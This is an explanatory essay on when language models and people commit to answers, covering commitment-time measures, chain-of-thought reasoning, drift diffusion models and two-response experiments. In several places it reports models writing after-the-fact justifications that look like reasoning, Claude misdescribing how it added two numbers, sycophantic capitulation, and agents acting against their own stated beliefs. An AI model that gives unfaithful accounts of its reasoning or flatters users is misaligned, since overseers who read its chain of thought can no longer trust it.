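# When a model should be allowed to commit to an answer before deliberating

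## What it means to commit to an answer

To commit to an answer is to settle on it, so that further thinking doesn't change it. People and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do this before they have finished thinking, and sometimes before they have started. Committing early saves effort if more thought would have led to the same answer and does harm if it would have led to a better one, but the two cases can look identical from the outside.

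The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI by a large international group of researchers, prints two replies, adapted from real AI output, to a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until it meets the grinder, and stays dry until it drowns. One model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then justified the answer line by line. It said that sugar is white but looks dark in a cup of coffee, that people keep it on a high shelf and crush it later, and that it stays dry until it falls in the tea. The other model wrote out its thinking first. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean, partly because of the morning light. That answer is right, although the sentence in which the model rejects the pencil and the candle does not really make sense.

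A third way to reply is to say "a sugar cube" and stop. The explained answer looks better supported than the bare one, but both rest on the same guess.

### Settling, stating and acting

In ordinary speech, people use "commit" to mean settling on an answer, stating it, or acting on it. An interviewer may make up their mind about a candidate in the first minute, tell colleagues that evening, and send the offer a week later. These events usually happen close together, and nobody needs to distinguish them. But the interviewer can change their mind before telling colleagues, or tell them one thing and then do another.

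For language models, researchers have put a clock on the first gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, work with yes-or-no questions. At each point in the model's text they compute how probable the model makes each answer as the next thing to be written, and take the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A δ of zero means that "yes" and "no" split their combined probability evenly, and a δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of it. The answer's *onset* is the first point at which a program can identify the answer from the text. The *commitment time* is the earliest point before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by a set margin and the favoured answer stays the same until onset. The *lead* is the number of words or pieces of words between the commitment time and the onset.

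This definition can be applied only after the model has finished writing, because its favoured answer could change until then. It also refers to the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so the time of commitment is measured the same way for right and wrong answers.

A model also hasn't necessarily committed to an answer just because it can give that answer early. A common test is forced answering, which cuts off the model's reasoning at some point and makes it answer at once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a strict version, which counts a model as committed to the right answer only from the point after which every forced answer is right. The models it tested could often give the correct answer straight from the question, but then gave wrong answers when interrupted partway through their reasoning, and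 became consistently right only near the end.

Agents, which are language models that take actions as well as produce text, can act against what they state. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model walk through a small maze written out as text. They describe three cases in which the model chose a direction even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Three cases show only that this can happen. Still, acting is often the commitment that matters most, because an agent can't unsend an email the way a model can correct a statement in its next sentence.

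### How a language model writes

Most language models produce text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds you lose your memory, and in each interval you can read the board and add a single word. Anything you want to carry forward has to go on the board. In symbols, if $S_k$ is the text so far and $M$ is the model, then

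$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "add to the end". The model reads everything written so far, produces one more token, and starts again from the longer text. Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but these contain nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.

An explanation written after an answer therefore cannot have shaped that answer. The first model wrote "sugar cube" before its three supporting points, so the points depended on the answer. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) describes the same pattern in models of that year, several of which declared that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and then defended the claim. Asking for the reasoning first could change the answer.

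A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one by showing them a few worked examples, and the models became much better at mathematical word problems. The researchers chose the name partly to distinguish it from explanations, which usually come after the answer. When the worked examples gave the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without any examples in the question. Each pass through the model can do only a limited amount of computation, so a longer chain lets the model spread a calculation over more passes.

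If an answer settles before it appears in the text, researchers can look for it in the model's *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines these as the long lists of numbers a model works on between the words going in and the words coming out. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, can sometimes predict the final answer before the model has written any of it.

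Activations also complicate the whiteboard picture, because a model can use them to prepare for words it has not yet written. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude wrote a rhymed couplet, it had candidate rhymes active before it began the second line. So the computation that produced "sugar cube" may have drawn on some of the points listed in the explanation, even though the explanation itself came too late to affect the answer.

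A model's later explanation may not correctly describe the computation that produced its answer. For example, Claude correctly adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum roughly and, in parallel, calculating the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, it incorrectly says it used the standard method of carrying the one.

A diffusion language model starts with every position blank and fills the positions in over many rounds, rather than writing from left to right. It usually fixes the tokens with the highest confidence first. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking Out of Order* that such a model can place its answer before its reasoning in the text and still work out the reasoning before the answer is final, so the order of the text is a poor guide to the order in which the model worked.

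### Early, premature and after the fact

*Deliberation* is thinking that could still change the answer, whether it happens in a person's head or in a model's written steps. Text that sounds thoughtful but can no longer change the answer is not deliberation.

*Early commitment* means settling on an answer before deliberation is complete. Someone who answers "56" to seven times eight without working it out has committed early, but harmlessly. *Premature commitment* is early commitment to a wrong answer that further thought or information would have corrected. For example, a man who needs to wash his car hears that the car wash is 100 metres away and decides to walk. He would have seen his mistake if he had pictured himself arriving without the car.

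Speed does not distinguish the two, since "fifty-six" and "sugar cube" can come equally fast. A slow answer can also be premature, if the decider stops just before the check that would have caught the error. Calling a commitment premature is a claim about what would have happened with more thought, which nobody observes in a single case. With a model, a researcher can at least run the same question again and allow a longer chain of thought.

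The car-wash question comes from *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), which tested it on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Even with ample room to think, the model recommended walking in at least 85% of runs under every set of instructions. Simple haste doesn't explain this well, because more thinking of the kind this model does would rarely have corrected the answer, though almost any adult would find the right one in a few seconds. This is only one model and one question, but it shows that the definition must specify whose further thought counts. An answer can be premature by the standard of a careful person but mostly not by the standard of the model itself.

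Researchers often use the term more loosely. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, a commitment is premature if the model's final answer is wrong, already leads by the midpoint of its reasoning, and stays ahead to the end. This is easy to measure, but it would also include cases where the model could not read the picture and more thinking would not have helped. Yu and colleagues apply the term to answers that the required format makes a model give before its reasoning.

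*Post-hoc justification* is reasoning produced to support an answer already settled, which could not have changed it. The sugar-cube model's line-by-line defence is an example, because the model wrote it after giving its answer. Post-hoc justification is harder to identify when the chain of thought comes before the stated answer but after the answer has settled in the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such answers "pre-committed". On most of their tasks, deleting the chain seldom changed the model's answer. Replacing it with a misleading chain changed the answer more often. So different reasoning could still change an answer that did not depend on the reasoning the model wrote. It is much easier to show that reasoning did not change an answer than that it could not have, and only the second makes the reasoning a pure justification.

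The opposite failure is *capitulation*, which means giving up an answer because someone objected, without a good reason to think it wrong. For example, a pupil might correctly write 56, then change it to 54 because a classmate frowns. In language models, capitulation is a form of sycophancy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means being inaccurate. Trying to make a decider less stubborn risks making it capitulate instead.

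### Defect or economy

On one view, early commitment is a defect because it locks in errors and undermines the reasoning that follows. Jo argues that once the answer is fixed, the model tends to argue for it rather than derive it. The prose can still look diligent, which is a problem for anyone who reads a model's chain of thought to check its work. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found more flaws in chains where the model commits before completing its reasoning, which is some evidence for this view. But the finding is a correlation, and a flawed chain can still end in a right answer, so it is a stronger reason to distrust the reasoning than the result.

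The other view is that a model should commit early to save time and computation, because most further thought doesn't change the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looks for the *commitment boundary*, the step in a chain of thought after which the model's answer no longer changes. Reasoning models often cross it well before they stop writing, and cutting the chain there shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy.

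Those who see early commitment as economy and those who see it as a defect disagree less about the facts than about the right comparison. The first group compares a chain of thought with a shortened copy of itself and finds the same answer. The second compares it with a chain the model never wrote, in which the question stayed open for longer. A model can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. For example, Qwen3-8B told people to walk to the car wash only about five percentage points more often with its thinking switched off than with it on. Cutting the thinking would have saved a great deal of text with very little loss of accuracy, but the model would still have made the mistake of telling people to leave behind the car they wanted to wash.

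## How much evidence to wait for before deciding

In the 1940s statisticians worked out how to balance the drawbacks of waiting against the risk of a wrong answer in a simple case, where there are two possible answers and each step brings new evidence. Psychologists have since used the same mathematics to describe how people and animals decide. It fits reasoning less well, because thinking harder about a riddle brings no new evidence about it, but it still shows what should determine when to answer.

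### Wald's sequential test

*Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes a financial adviser who has to recommend buying or selling each of a series of assets. Each asset is rising or falling in value overall, but the adviser sees only a noisy run of ups and downs. The adviser earns a commission for a right recommendation and pays a penalty for a wrong one, and every observation takes time that could be spent on the next asset.

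Suppose a rising asset goes up in 60% of observations and a falling one in 40%. An "up" is then 1.5 times as likely if the asset is rising as it is if the asset is falling, and a "down" is 1.5 times as likely if the asset is falling. Multiplying these ratios over all the observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_n = \frac{p(y_1 \mid \text{rising})}{p(y_1 \mid \text{falling})} \times \cdots \times \frac{p(y_n \mid \text{rising})}{p(y_n \mid \text{falling})}$$

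Three ups and a down give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 2.25. If the adviser initially thought rising and falling were equally likely, the odds are now 2.25 to 1 on rising, a probability of about 69%.

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently, turns this into a rule for when to stop. The adviser updates the ratio after each observation. If the ratio has reached an upper limit, the adviser recommends buying. If it has fallen to a lower limit, the adviser recommends selling. Otherwise, the adviser takes another observation. These limits are the adviser's *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence at which a decider stops and answers.

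In this example the ratio depends only on how many more ups than downs there have been. If the adviser stops at a lead of three in either direction, about 23% of the recommendations are wrong, and each takes about eight observations on average. A lead of six reduces errors to 8% but takes 25 observations. An adviser who fixed the number of observations in advance would need nearly 50 to do as well, because they would keep watching assets whose direction was already clear. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes the observations are independent, meaning that once you know whether the asset is rising, one observation doesn't help you predict the next.

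### Drift, noise and threshold

As the observations come faster and each carries less evidence, the adviser's running total approaches a continuous line that wanders up and down. This is the *drift diffusion model*. Psychologists often test it by showing people a cloud of flickering dots, a few of which move together, and asking whether those dots are moving left or right.

Let $x$ be the evidence so far for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one. It starts at zero, and over a short time $dt$ it changes by

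$$dx = A\,dt + c\,dW$$

The *drift* $A$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer. The *noise* is the random fluctuations $dW$, which average out to zero, and $c$ sets its size. The decider gives the right answer if $x$ reaches the threshold $z$ first and the wrong one if it reaches $-z$ first. On an easy question, the drift is large compared with the noise.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the share of wrong answers, ER, and the mean decision time, DT, as

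$$ER = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2Az/c^2}} \qquad\qquad DT = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{c^2}\right)$$

With $A$, $c$ and $z$ all equal to 1, a decider is wrong 12% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Doubling the threshold $z$ cuts errors to 2% but makes decisions take two and a half times as long. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models, some of them simplified networks of nerve cells, and showed that all but one reduce to this model under the right settings.

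### The threshold that earns the most

The decider can't change how hard a question is but can choose the threshold. Which threshold is best depends on the goal. Researchers often use the *reward rate*, the number of right answers per unit of time:

$$RR = \frac{1 - ER}{DT + D}$$

Here $D$ is the rest of the trial, which covers seeing the question, pressing a key and waiting for the next question. A higher threshold means more right answers per question but fewer questions. Bogacz and colleagues proved that exactly one threshold gives the highest reward rate, and that a decider who uses it will fall on the *optimal performance curve*:

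$$\frac{DT}{D} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{ER\,\ln\frac{1-ER}{ER}} + \dfrac{1}{1-2ER}}$$

The curve doesn't depend on drift, noise or threshold, so a researcher can check people against it using only their errors and timing. If the best threshold for a question gives 10% errors, ln(0.9/0.1) is about 2.20. The two terms in the denominator are then 1/(0.1 × 2.20) = 4.55 and 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and the decision time is $D$/5.80, or about 0.17$D$.

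| Errors at the best threshold | Decision time as a share of *D* | Decision time if *D* is 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.09 s |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.34 s |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.38 s |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.31 s |
| 45% | 0.05 | 0.09 s |

Each row is a different level of difficulty, with the hardest questions at the bottom. The best decision time peaks at just under a fifth of $D$, where errors are around 18%, and then falls. It is therefore best to answer both very easy and nearly hopeless questions quickly. On an easy question, a little evidence is enough. On a nearly hopeless one, even a lot of evidence would hardly improve on a random choice, so the time is better spent on the next question, as Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014) explain in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*. If a question carries no information, the best threshold is zero,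 which means guessing at once.

The best decision time also rises and then falls if the decider's goal is instead to minimize the sum of a fixed penalty per second and a fixed penalty per error. In that case, it peaks when about 13.5% of decisions are wrong.

But guessing quickly makes sense only if a wrong answer does little harm beyond the time it takes. *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010) considers what happens when each error also carries a penalty. If the penalty is larger than the reward for a right answer, a coin-flip guess loses on average, and the best policy on a hopeless question is not to answer. A chatbot is in this position if someone asks it for a drug dose it can't work out. It should stop thinking early and decline to answer rather than guess.

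### When the difficulty is unknown

The optimal performance curve applies to a run of equally hard questions. The threshold should then stay constant throughout each decision, because an answer with a given lead in evidence is equally likely to be right however long the lead took to build up. If difficulty varies and the decider can't tell in advance which questions are hard, an answer with the same lead can be less likely to be right as time passes.

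Suppose half of the adviser's assets go up 70% of the time when rising and 30% when falling, while the other half go up 50% of the time either way. After two ups in a row, the asset is 69% likely to be rising. After eleven ups and nine downs, the lead is also two, but the asset is only 57% likely to be rising, because the probability that it is one of the 50% assets is now 81%, compared with 46% after the two ups. Further observations probably won't help, and the next asset may be easier to judge, so the adviser should settle for less evidence than at the start.

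Malhotra and colleagues computed the best thresholds for mixtures of questions at two levels of difficulty. If some questions carry no information, the best threshold must eventually fall to zero. With a mixture of easy and medium questions, it stays level or even rises, because it is worth gathering more evidence on a medium question than on an easy one. A long wait is a reason to give up only when it suggests that the question is close to hopeless rather than moderately hard. A deadline is another reason to lower the threshold, because a guess is worth more than a late answer.

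People adjust their thresholds during a decision, at least in some conditions. In the six experiments of *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017), Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues showed people the evidence one piece at a time, so the researchers knew exactly how much each person had seen before answering. People changed their thresholds in the direction the theory predicts, but in several of the experiments they also lowered their thresholds when a constant one would have earned more.

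The evidence from other tasks is less clear. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, gave ten people deadlines of 0.8 or 1 second. Accuracy declined only slightly as the deadline approached, though it would have fallen to the level of guessing just before the deadline if people had lowered their thresholds optimally. They may not have had time to adjust their thresholds in such short decisions. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, reviewed experiments on humans and monkeys and concluded that researchers had not yet shown that thresholds generally fall during a decision. They added that lowering the threshold may be only slightly better than keeping it constant, which would give people little reason to learn the better policy.

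### How close people come to the best threshold

In many experiments, people wait longer than they should to maximise their reward. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, found that participants were on average slower and more accurate than the reward-maximising strategy required. The 30–50% of participants who earned the most did match the theory's predictions. This supports the theory less than it seems to, since high earners are likely to be the people whose thresholds happened to be near the best one.

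With practice, people get closer to waiting for the amount of evidence that would earn them the most. Balci and colleagues paid 17 adults two cents for each right answer about moving dots, in 13 to 15 daily sessions. Participants strongly favoured accuracy at first, but much less by the end. They used a single evidence threshold for all levels of difficulty, which cost them very little.

People may favour accuracy, even when doing so costs them money, because they dislike being wrong. They may also be sensibly allowing for their uncertainty about the best threshold, because setting it too high reduces the reward rate less than setting it too low by the same amount. For example, suppose the ratio of drift to noise is the one Bogacz and colleagues estimated for one participant in their 2006 paper, and the rest of the trial lasts one second. By their formulas, a threshold 50% below the best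 one loses about 8% of the reward rate, while one 50% above it loses only about 3%. Someone who doesn't know the best threshold exactly should therefore aim a little high.

The tasks may also make people look too cautious. Most experiments leave only a short gap between questions, so the best threshold is low. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, added 1.8 seconds to the wait after each error, which makes caution more rewarding. The average threshold was then close to the best one, although individuals ranged from far too hasty to far too cautious. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, also think differences in task design may explain some of the conflicting results. The experiments therefore don't establish that people have a general bias towards accuracy. They also mostly involve simple perceptual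 judgements, so their results may not carry over to reasoning problems, where an intuitive answer can come to mind at once.

### When another step is worth its cost

The trade-off applies to thinking as well as to watching. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general rule in their work on the value of computation. They treated each computation as an action with a cost. Its benefit comes from the chance that the decider will end up choosing a better answer, so the decider should continue as long as

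$$P(\text{answer changes}) \times (\text{average gain if it changes}) > \text{cost of thinking}$$

Suppose an accountant has added up an invoice and is 80% sure of the total. A right total is worth £50, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each check takes £1 worth of time. If the total is wrong, a check has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the error, and checks never raise false alarms. The first check therefore has a 10% chance of correcting the total, which makes it worth £5.

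If that check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 11%, and a second check is worth £2.78. After another clean result, a third is worth £1.47. A fourth would be worth only 76p, so the accountant should stop after three clean checks. With £500 at stake, they should stop after six. Raising the stakes tenfold only doubles the number of worthwhile checks, because each clean check makes the next one less likely to find an error.

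A decider who looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the adviser whose rising assets go up 60% of the time has seen a single up. One more observation is worth nothing by itself, because after another up the adviser will still recommend buying, and after a down the evidence is tied and buying is as good a guess as selling. But two more observations can put the downs ahead, and going by the best of three raises the chance of being right from 60% to 64.8%. Similarly, the next line of a long calculation may have no chance of changing the answer even though the whole calculation has a good chance of changing it.

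The rule also differs from methods that stop a model's reasoning once its confidence is high enough. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should continue if one simple check could make it certain, but should stop if more thought won't help, even though its confidence is the same in both cases.

### Where thinking differs from gathering evidence

The adviser gets new information by watching an asset for longer, but a person who thinks for longer about 17 × 24 gets none. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from that extra time. People and models do gain from it because they can't immediately work out everything that follows from a question.

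This kind of progress can be uneven. Someone working through a sum may have no useful clue to its answer until the last line, and a single idea can solve a riddle after ten minutes of failed attempts. The models that became reliably right only near the end of their calculations fit this pattern. A long wait without a clear lead suggests to the adviser that the asset may be hopeless, but partway through a calculation it may mean only that the calculation isn't finished. Lowering the threshold at that point would waste the work already done.

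Successive steps of reasoning are not independent samples either. Suppose the accountant's check still catches half of all errors, but the accountant will miss the same errors every time, perhaps because they always read a smudged 7 as a 1. The first check is still worth £5, but later checks are worth nothing. Once the first check finds no error, the chance of an error stays at 11% however many more checks follow. An accountant who believed the checks were independent would think that three clean ones had reduced it to 3%. A model that rereads its own working can make the same mistake, since whatever led it to write a wrong line may also lead it to accept that line.

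More time can fail to help even within the mathematics of drift and noise. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which the drift varies from question to question, with an average of $m_A$ and a standard deviation of $s_A$. On some questions the drift is negative, so the evidence leads towards the wrong answer. No threshold, however high, can then bring the error rate below

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_A}{s_A}\right)$$

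where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, this is 16%. The car-wash question seems to have been of this kind for Qwen3-8B, since thinking hardly helped it. On such a question, further deliberation of the same kind mainly makes the decider more confident in the mistake.

Another version of the model adds a term for evidence that feeds on itself:

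$$dx = (\lambda x + A)\,dt + c\,dW$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, a lead in either direction tends to reinforce itself, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Compared with the adviser's picture, this better describes someone who interprets each new consideration in favour of the answer they already prefer. Some answers stay wrong however long the decider waits, about 4% of them with the values that Bogacz and colleagues used in one simulation ($A = 2.19$, $c = 1$, $\lambda = 3$). A majority vote over three fresh attempts would cut this to about 0.4%, provided that the noise was different each time. But if the drift itself is negative, fresh attempts will tend to reach the same wrong answer.

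## First answers and second thoughts in people

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Nearly everyone who gets this wrong knows enough arithmetic to get it right, so the mistake looks like a clear case of premature commitment. Psychologists have used puzzles like this to study people's first answers and how often more thought improves them.

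### The older picture

*Dual-process theory* divides thinking into intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, and deliberation, which is slow and uses working memory (the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about). In the version that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), people rely on intuition by default and only sometimes deliberate. Intuition is often right, but on a puzzle like the bat and ball it produces "10 cents", and people reach "5 cents" only if they deliberate and override it.

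*Slower is not always better* reports that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem took longer than people who answered "10 cents". In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) rewrote some puzzles of this type so that the tempting answer was also correct, and people answered faster. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), time pressure and distraction lowered accuracy modestly, from 62% to 52%.

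None of this shows that people who reach the right answer began with a wrong one. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) points out that someone who takes a long time to reach "5 cents" may never have considered "10 cents". To find out, researchers need to know each person's first answer as well as their last.

### Answering twice

Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the *two-response experiment* in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like to give a second answer. Bago and De Neys added a deadline and a memory task to stop people from deliberating over the first answer.

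In each trial, participants saw a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds and had to remember it. They then saw the names of two groups of people in a study, such as clowns and accountants. Two seconds later, they read that one person from the study was funny. After another two seconds, they saw the numbers, 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and had to choose which group the person more likely belonged to. They had three seconds to click on an answer, about as long as other people took just to read the problem and click at random. They rated their confidence, then saw the problem again with no deadline. In most later studies, participants report the dot pattern before this second attempt, so that they can deliberate without having to remember it.

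The relative numbers of accountants and clowns matter far more than the word "funny," which suggests a clown. Before the description, the odds are 199 to 1 that the person is an accountant. If a clown is four times as likely as an accountant to be called funny, the odds are still about 50 to 1, a probability of 98%.

Bago and De Neys also used syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, if all flowers need water and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are flowers, although they are. Four experiments with 419 people in total gave these averages for the problems where the tempting answer was wrong:

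| First and second answer | Base-rate problems (like the clowns) | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |
| Wrong both times | 57% | 48% |

Of the correct final answers, 75% of those to base-rate problems and 88% of those to syllogisms were already correct the first time, whereas the older picture predicts that people who finish with the right answer will usually have started with the wrong one. After thinking again, people corrected only 15% of their wrong first answers to base-rate problems and 11% of those to syllogisms. They also changed 10% and 8% of their right first answers to wrong ones. Overall, the extra thinking raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on base-rate problems and two on syllogisms.

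Deliberation helps more on some other tasks. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *Intuitive Insight*, asked 200 people to find a word that combines with each of three others, such as "bank" for river, note and account. Accuracy rose from about 49% on the first attempt to 66% on the second, so people must have corrected at least a third of their first errors. Even so, when the final answer was correct, the first answer had already been correct about 72% of the time. On the hardest tenth of the puzzles, that figure was only about a third. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the main result to simpler tasks, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

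### What deliberation adds to a right answer

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys suggests that deliberation often helps people justify an answer they already have. When he and Bago asked people to explain their answers, many could not explain a correct first answer, but most could after thinking. Similarly, an adult who instantly says that three tens are thirty may have to stop and add ten, ten and ten to show why.

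Looking for a reason after reaching an answer is useful even if the answer stays the same, because other people can check a reason more easily than a hunch. Someone who looks for a reason, and would drop the answer if they couldn't find one, is still deliberating rather than just justifying the answer after the fact.

A correct hunch may come from earlier deliberation. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 variations on the bat-and-ball problem without telling them whether their answers were right. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats. The tempting answer is 40 cats, but the right answer is 20, since 320 dogs and 20 cats make 340. About 61% of participants gave mostly wrong answers throughout, on both their first and second attempts.

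Another 24 people either learned to solve the problems or could solve them from the start, but only five of them began with a correct first answer. Most of the others first found the solution when they had time to think, and after one or two such successes their first answers were right too. Even the five who began correctly may have been remembering the solution, since 26 of the 62 participants said they had seen the original puzzle before.

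An explanation from someone else can have the same effect. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave French speakers three practice problems of each type, and after each one explained the right answer and why the tempting one was wrong. Immediately afterwards, most of them gave correct first answers to new problems of the same kind. So people can often answer correctly without deliberating at that moment, but they may have needed to deliberate earlier to learn how.

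### Whether the first answers are really intuitive

People in these experiments may still deliberate despite having only three seconds to answer and a pattern of four dots to remember. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) note that researchers choose deadlines somewhat arbitrarily and that participants don't always keep to them. In an online study, participants can also photograph the pattern instead of memorising it.

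De Neys replies that shorter deadlines and harder patterns typically leave the results unchanged. He also concedes that no experiment can completely rule out deliberation, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. A defender of the older view can therefore always say that the deadline should have been shorter. This is as much a weakness of the theory as of the experiments. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) question whether intuition and deliberation need separate mechanisms. If they don't, there may be no sharp boundary between them.

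Some correct first answers are lucky guesses. Both of Bago and De Neys's tasks had two options, so a guesser would be right half the time. On control problems, where the tempting answer was correct, people's first answers were right 93% of the time for base-rate problems and 77% of the time for syllogisms. If all the errors came from guessing, and people guessed equally often on the tricky problems, guessing could explain about a fifth of the correct first answers to tricky base-rate problems but half of those to tricky syllogisms. The base-rate result is therefore more convincing.

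The researchers also discard trials in which a participant misses the deadline or forgets the pattern. In Beucler and De Neys's second experiment, this removed 37% of the trials. In some of these, the person probably had no quick answer but found one later, so the true share of correct answers that came at once may be lower than reported. This matters less for the base-rate problems, because Bago and De Neys found about the same share when they used neither a deadline nor a memory task.

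A correct first answer may also come from a shortcut simpler than logic. Someone who always picks the larger group will get the clown problem right without weighing the numbers against the description. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* examines whether people who seem to sense that an argument is valid are really responding to superficial features of its wording. Such shortcuts can still be useful, but they give wrong answers when they conflict with logic.

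Researchers still dispute whether most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. Meyer and Frederick, who reported 59 studies of the problem with more than 73,000 participants in 2023, doubt that they are, according to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. They also found that almost half of online participants stuck with "10 cents" even after being told it was wrong; deliberation can't correct an error if people don't know what else to try.

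### The feeling of rightness

The older view has trouble explaining how people know when to think again. If people can reach the right answer only by deliberating, they would have to deliberate before they could discover that their intuition was wrong.

Thompson proposes that an intuitive answer comes with a *feeling of rightness*, a quick sense of how likely it is to be correct. People keep the answer if the feeling is strong, but if it is weak, they spend longer on the problem and are more likely to change their answer. This works like the decision threshold in the drift diffusion model, except that the person compares a feeling, rather than the evidence itself, with the threshold.

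De Neys offers a rough formula for a case where two intuitions compete. If their strengths are $I_1$ and $I_2$, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

and they deliberate for as long as $U$ stays above a threshold. If "clown" has a strength of 0.9 and "accountant" 0.3, the uncertainty is only 0.4, and the person may simply answer "clown". If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.9, and they will probably think again. De Neys presents this as a first sketch and notes one flaw: two very weak intuitions produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones. The formula does show how a person can fail to notice a mistake. A strong wrong intuition with no serious rival produces almost no uncertainty, and so no reason to think.

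How right a first answer feels is a better predictor of whether people will change it than of whether it is wrong. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people were very confident when they gave the same answer twice, whether it was right or wrong. They were less confident in first answers that they went on to change, and took longer over the second attempt. Valerjev and Dujmović (2023), in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, note that confidence often follows the speed of an answer more closely than its accuracy. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the wrong answer "10 cents" feels right because it comes to mind quickly.

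But people have some awareness of their errors. In many studies, those who give the tempting wrong answer are somewhat less confident than they are on control problems where the tempting answer is right. In the word puzzles, people were also more confident in correct first answers than in wrong ones, probably because they could see that a wrong word didn't fit with the other three. Still, people can notice an error without finding a better answer, and their confidence in a wrong answer didn't predict whether they would go on to correct it.

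### Changing answers in examinations

Students often hear that they should trust their first instinct on multiple-choice exams. Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller tested this advice in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (2005) by looking for eraser marks on the answer sheets of 1,561 psychology students. About 51% of the changes were from wrong to right, 25% were from right to wrong, and the rest were from one wrong answer to another. Yet most of the students the researchers asked believed that changing an answer was more likely to hurt than help.

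The researchers traced this belief to regret. Students felt worse about a mistake after changing a right answer than after keeping a wrong one, and they remembered the changed answers more easily.

The study shows that a student who has found a reason to prefer another answer shouldn't reject it merely because it came second. It doesn't show that students should change more of their answers. The students changed the ones they had come to doubt, perhaps often because they had misread the question or because a later one jogged their memory, and eraser marks don't show which answers they reconsidered and kept.

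The two-response experiments partly support this. Changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about three to one on base-rate problems and by less than two to one on syllogisms.

### Doctors who stop too soon

In medicine, *premature closure* means settling on a diagnosis without continuing to consider reasonable alternatives. A doctor who sees chest pain and a recent cough may diagnose a chest infection and never check for a blood clot in the lung. Mark Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine in 2005 and found that premature closure was the most common fault in the doctors' thinking.

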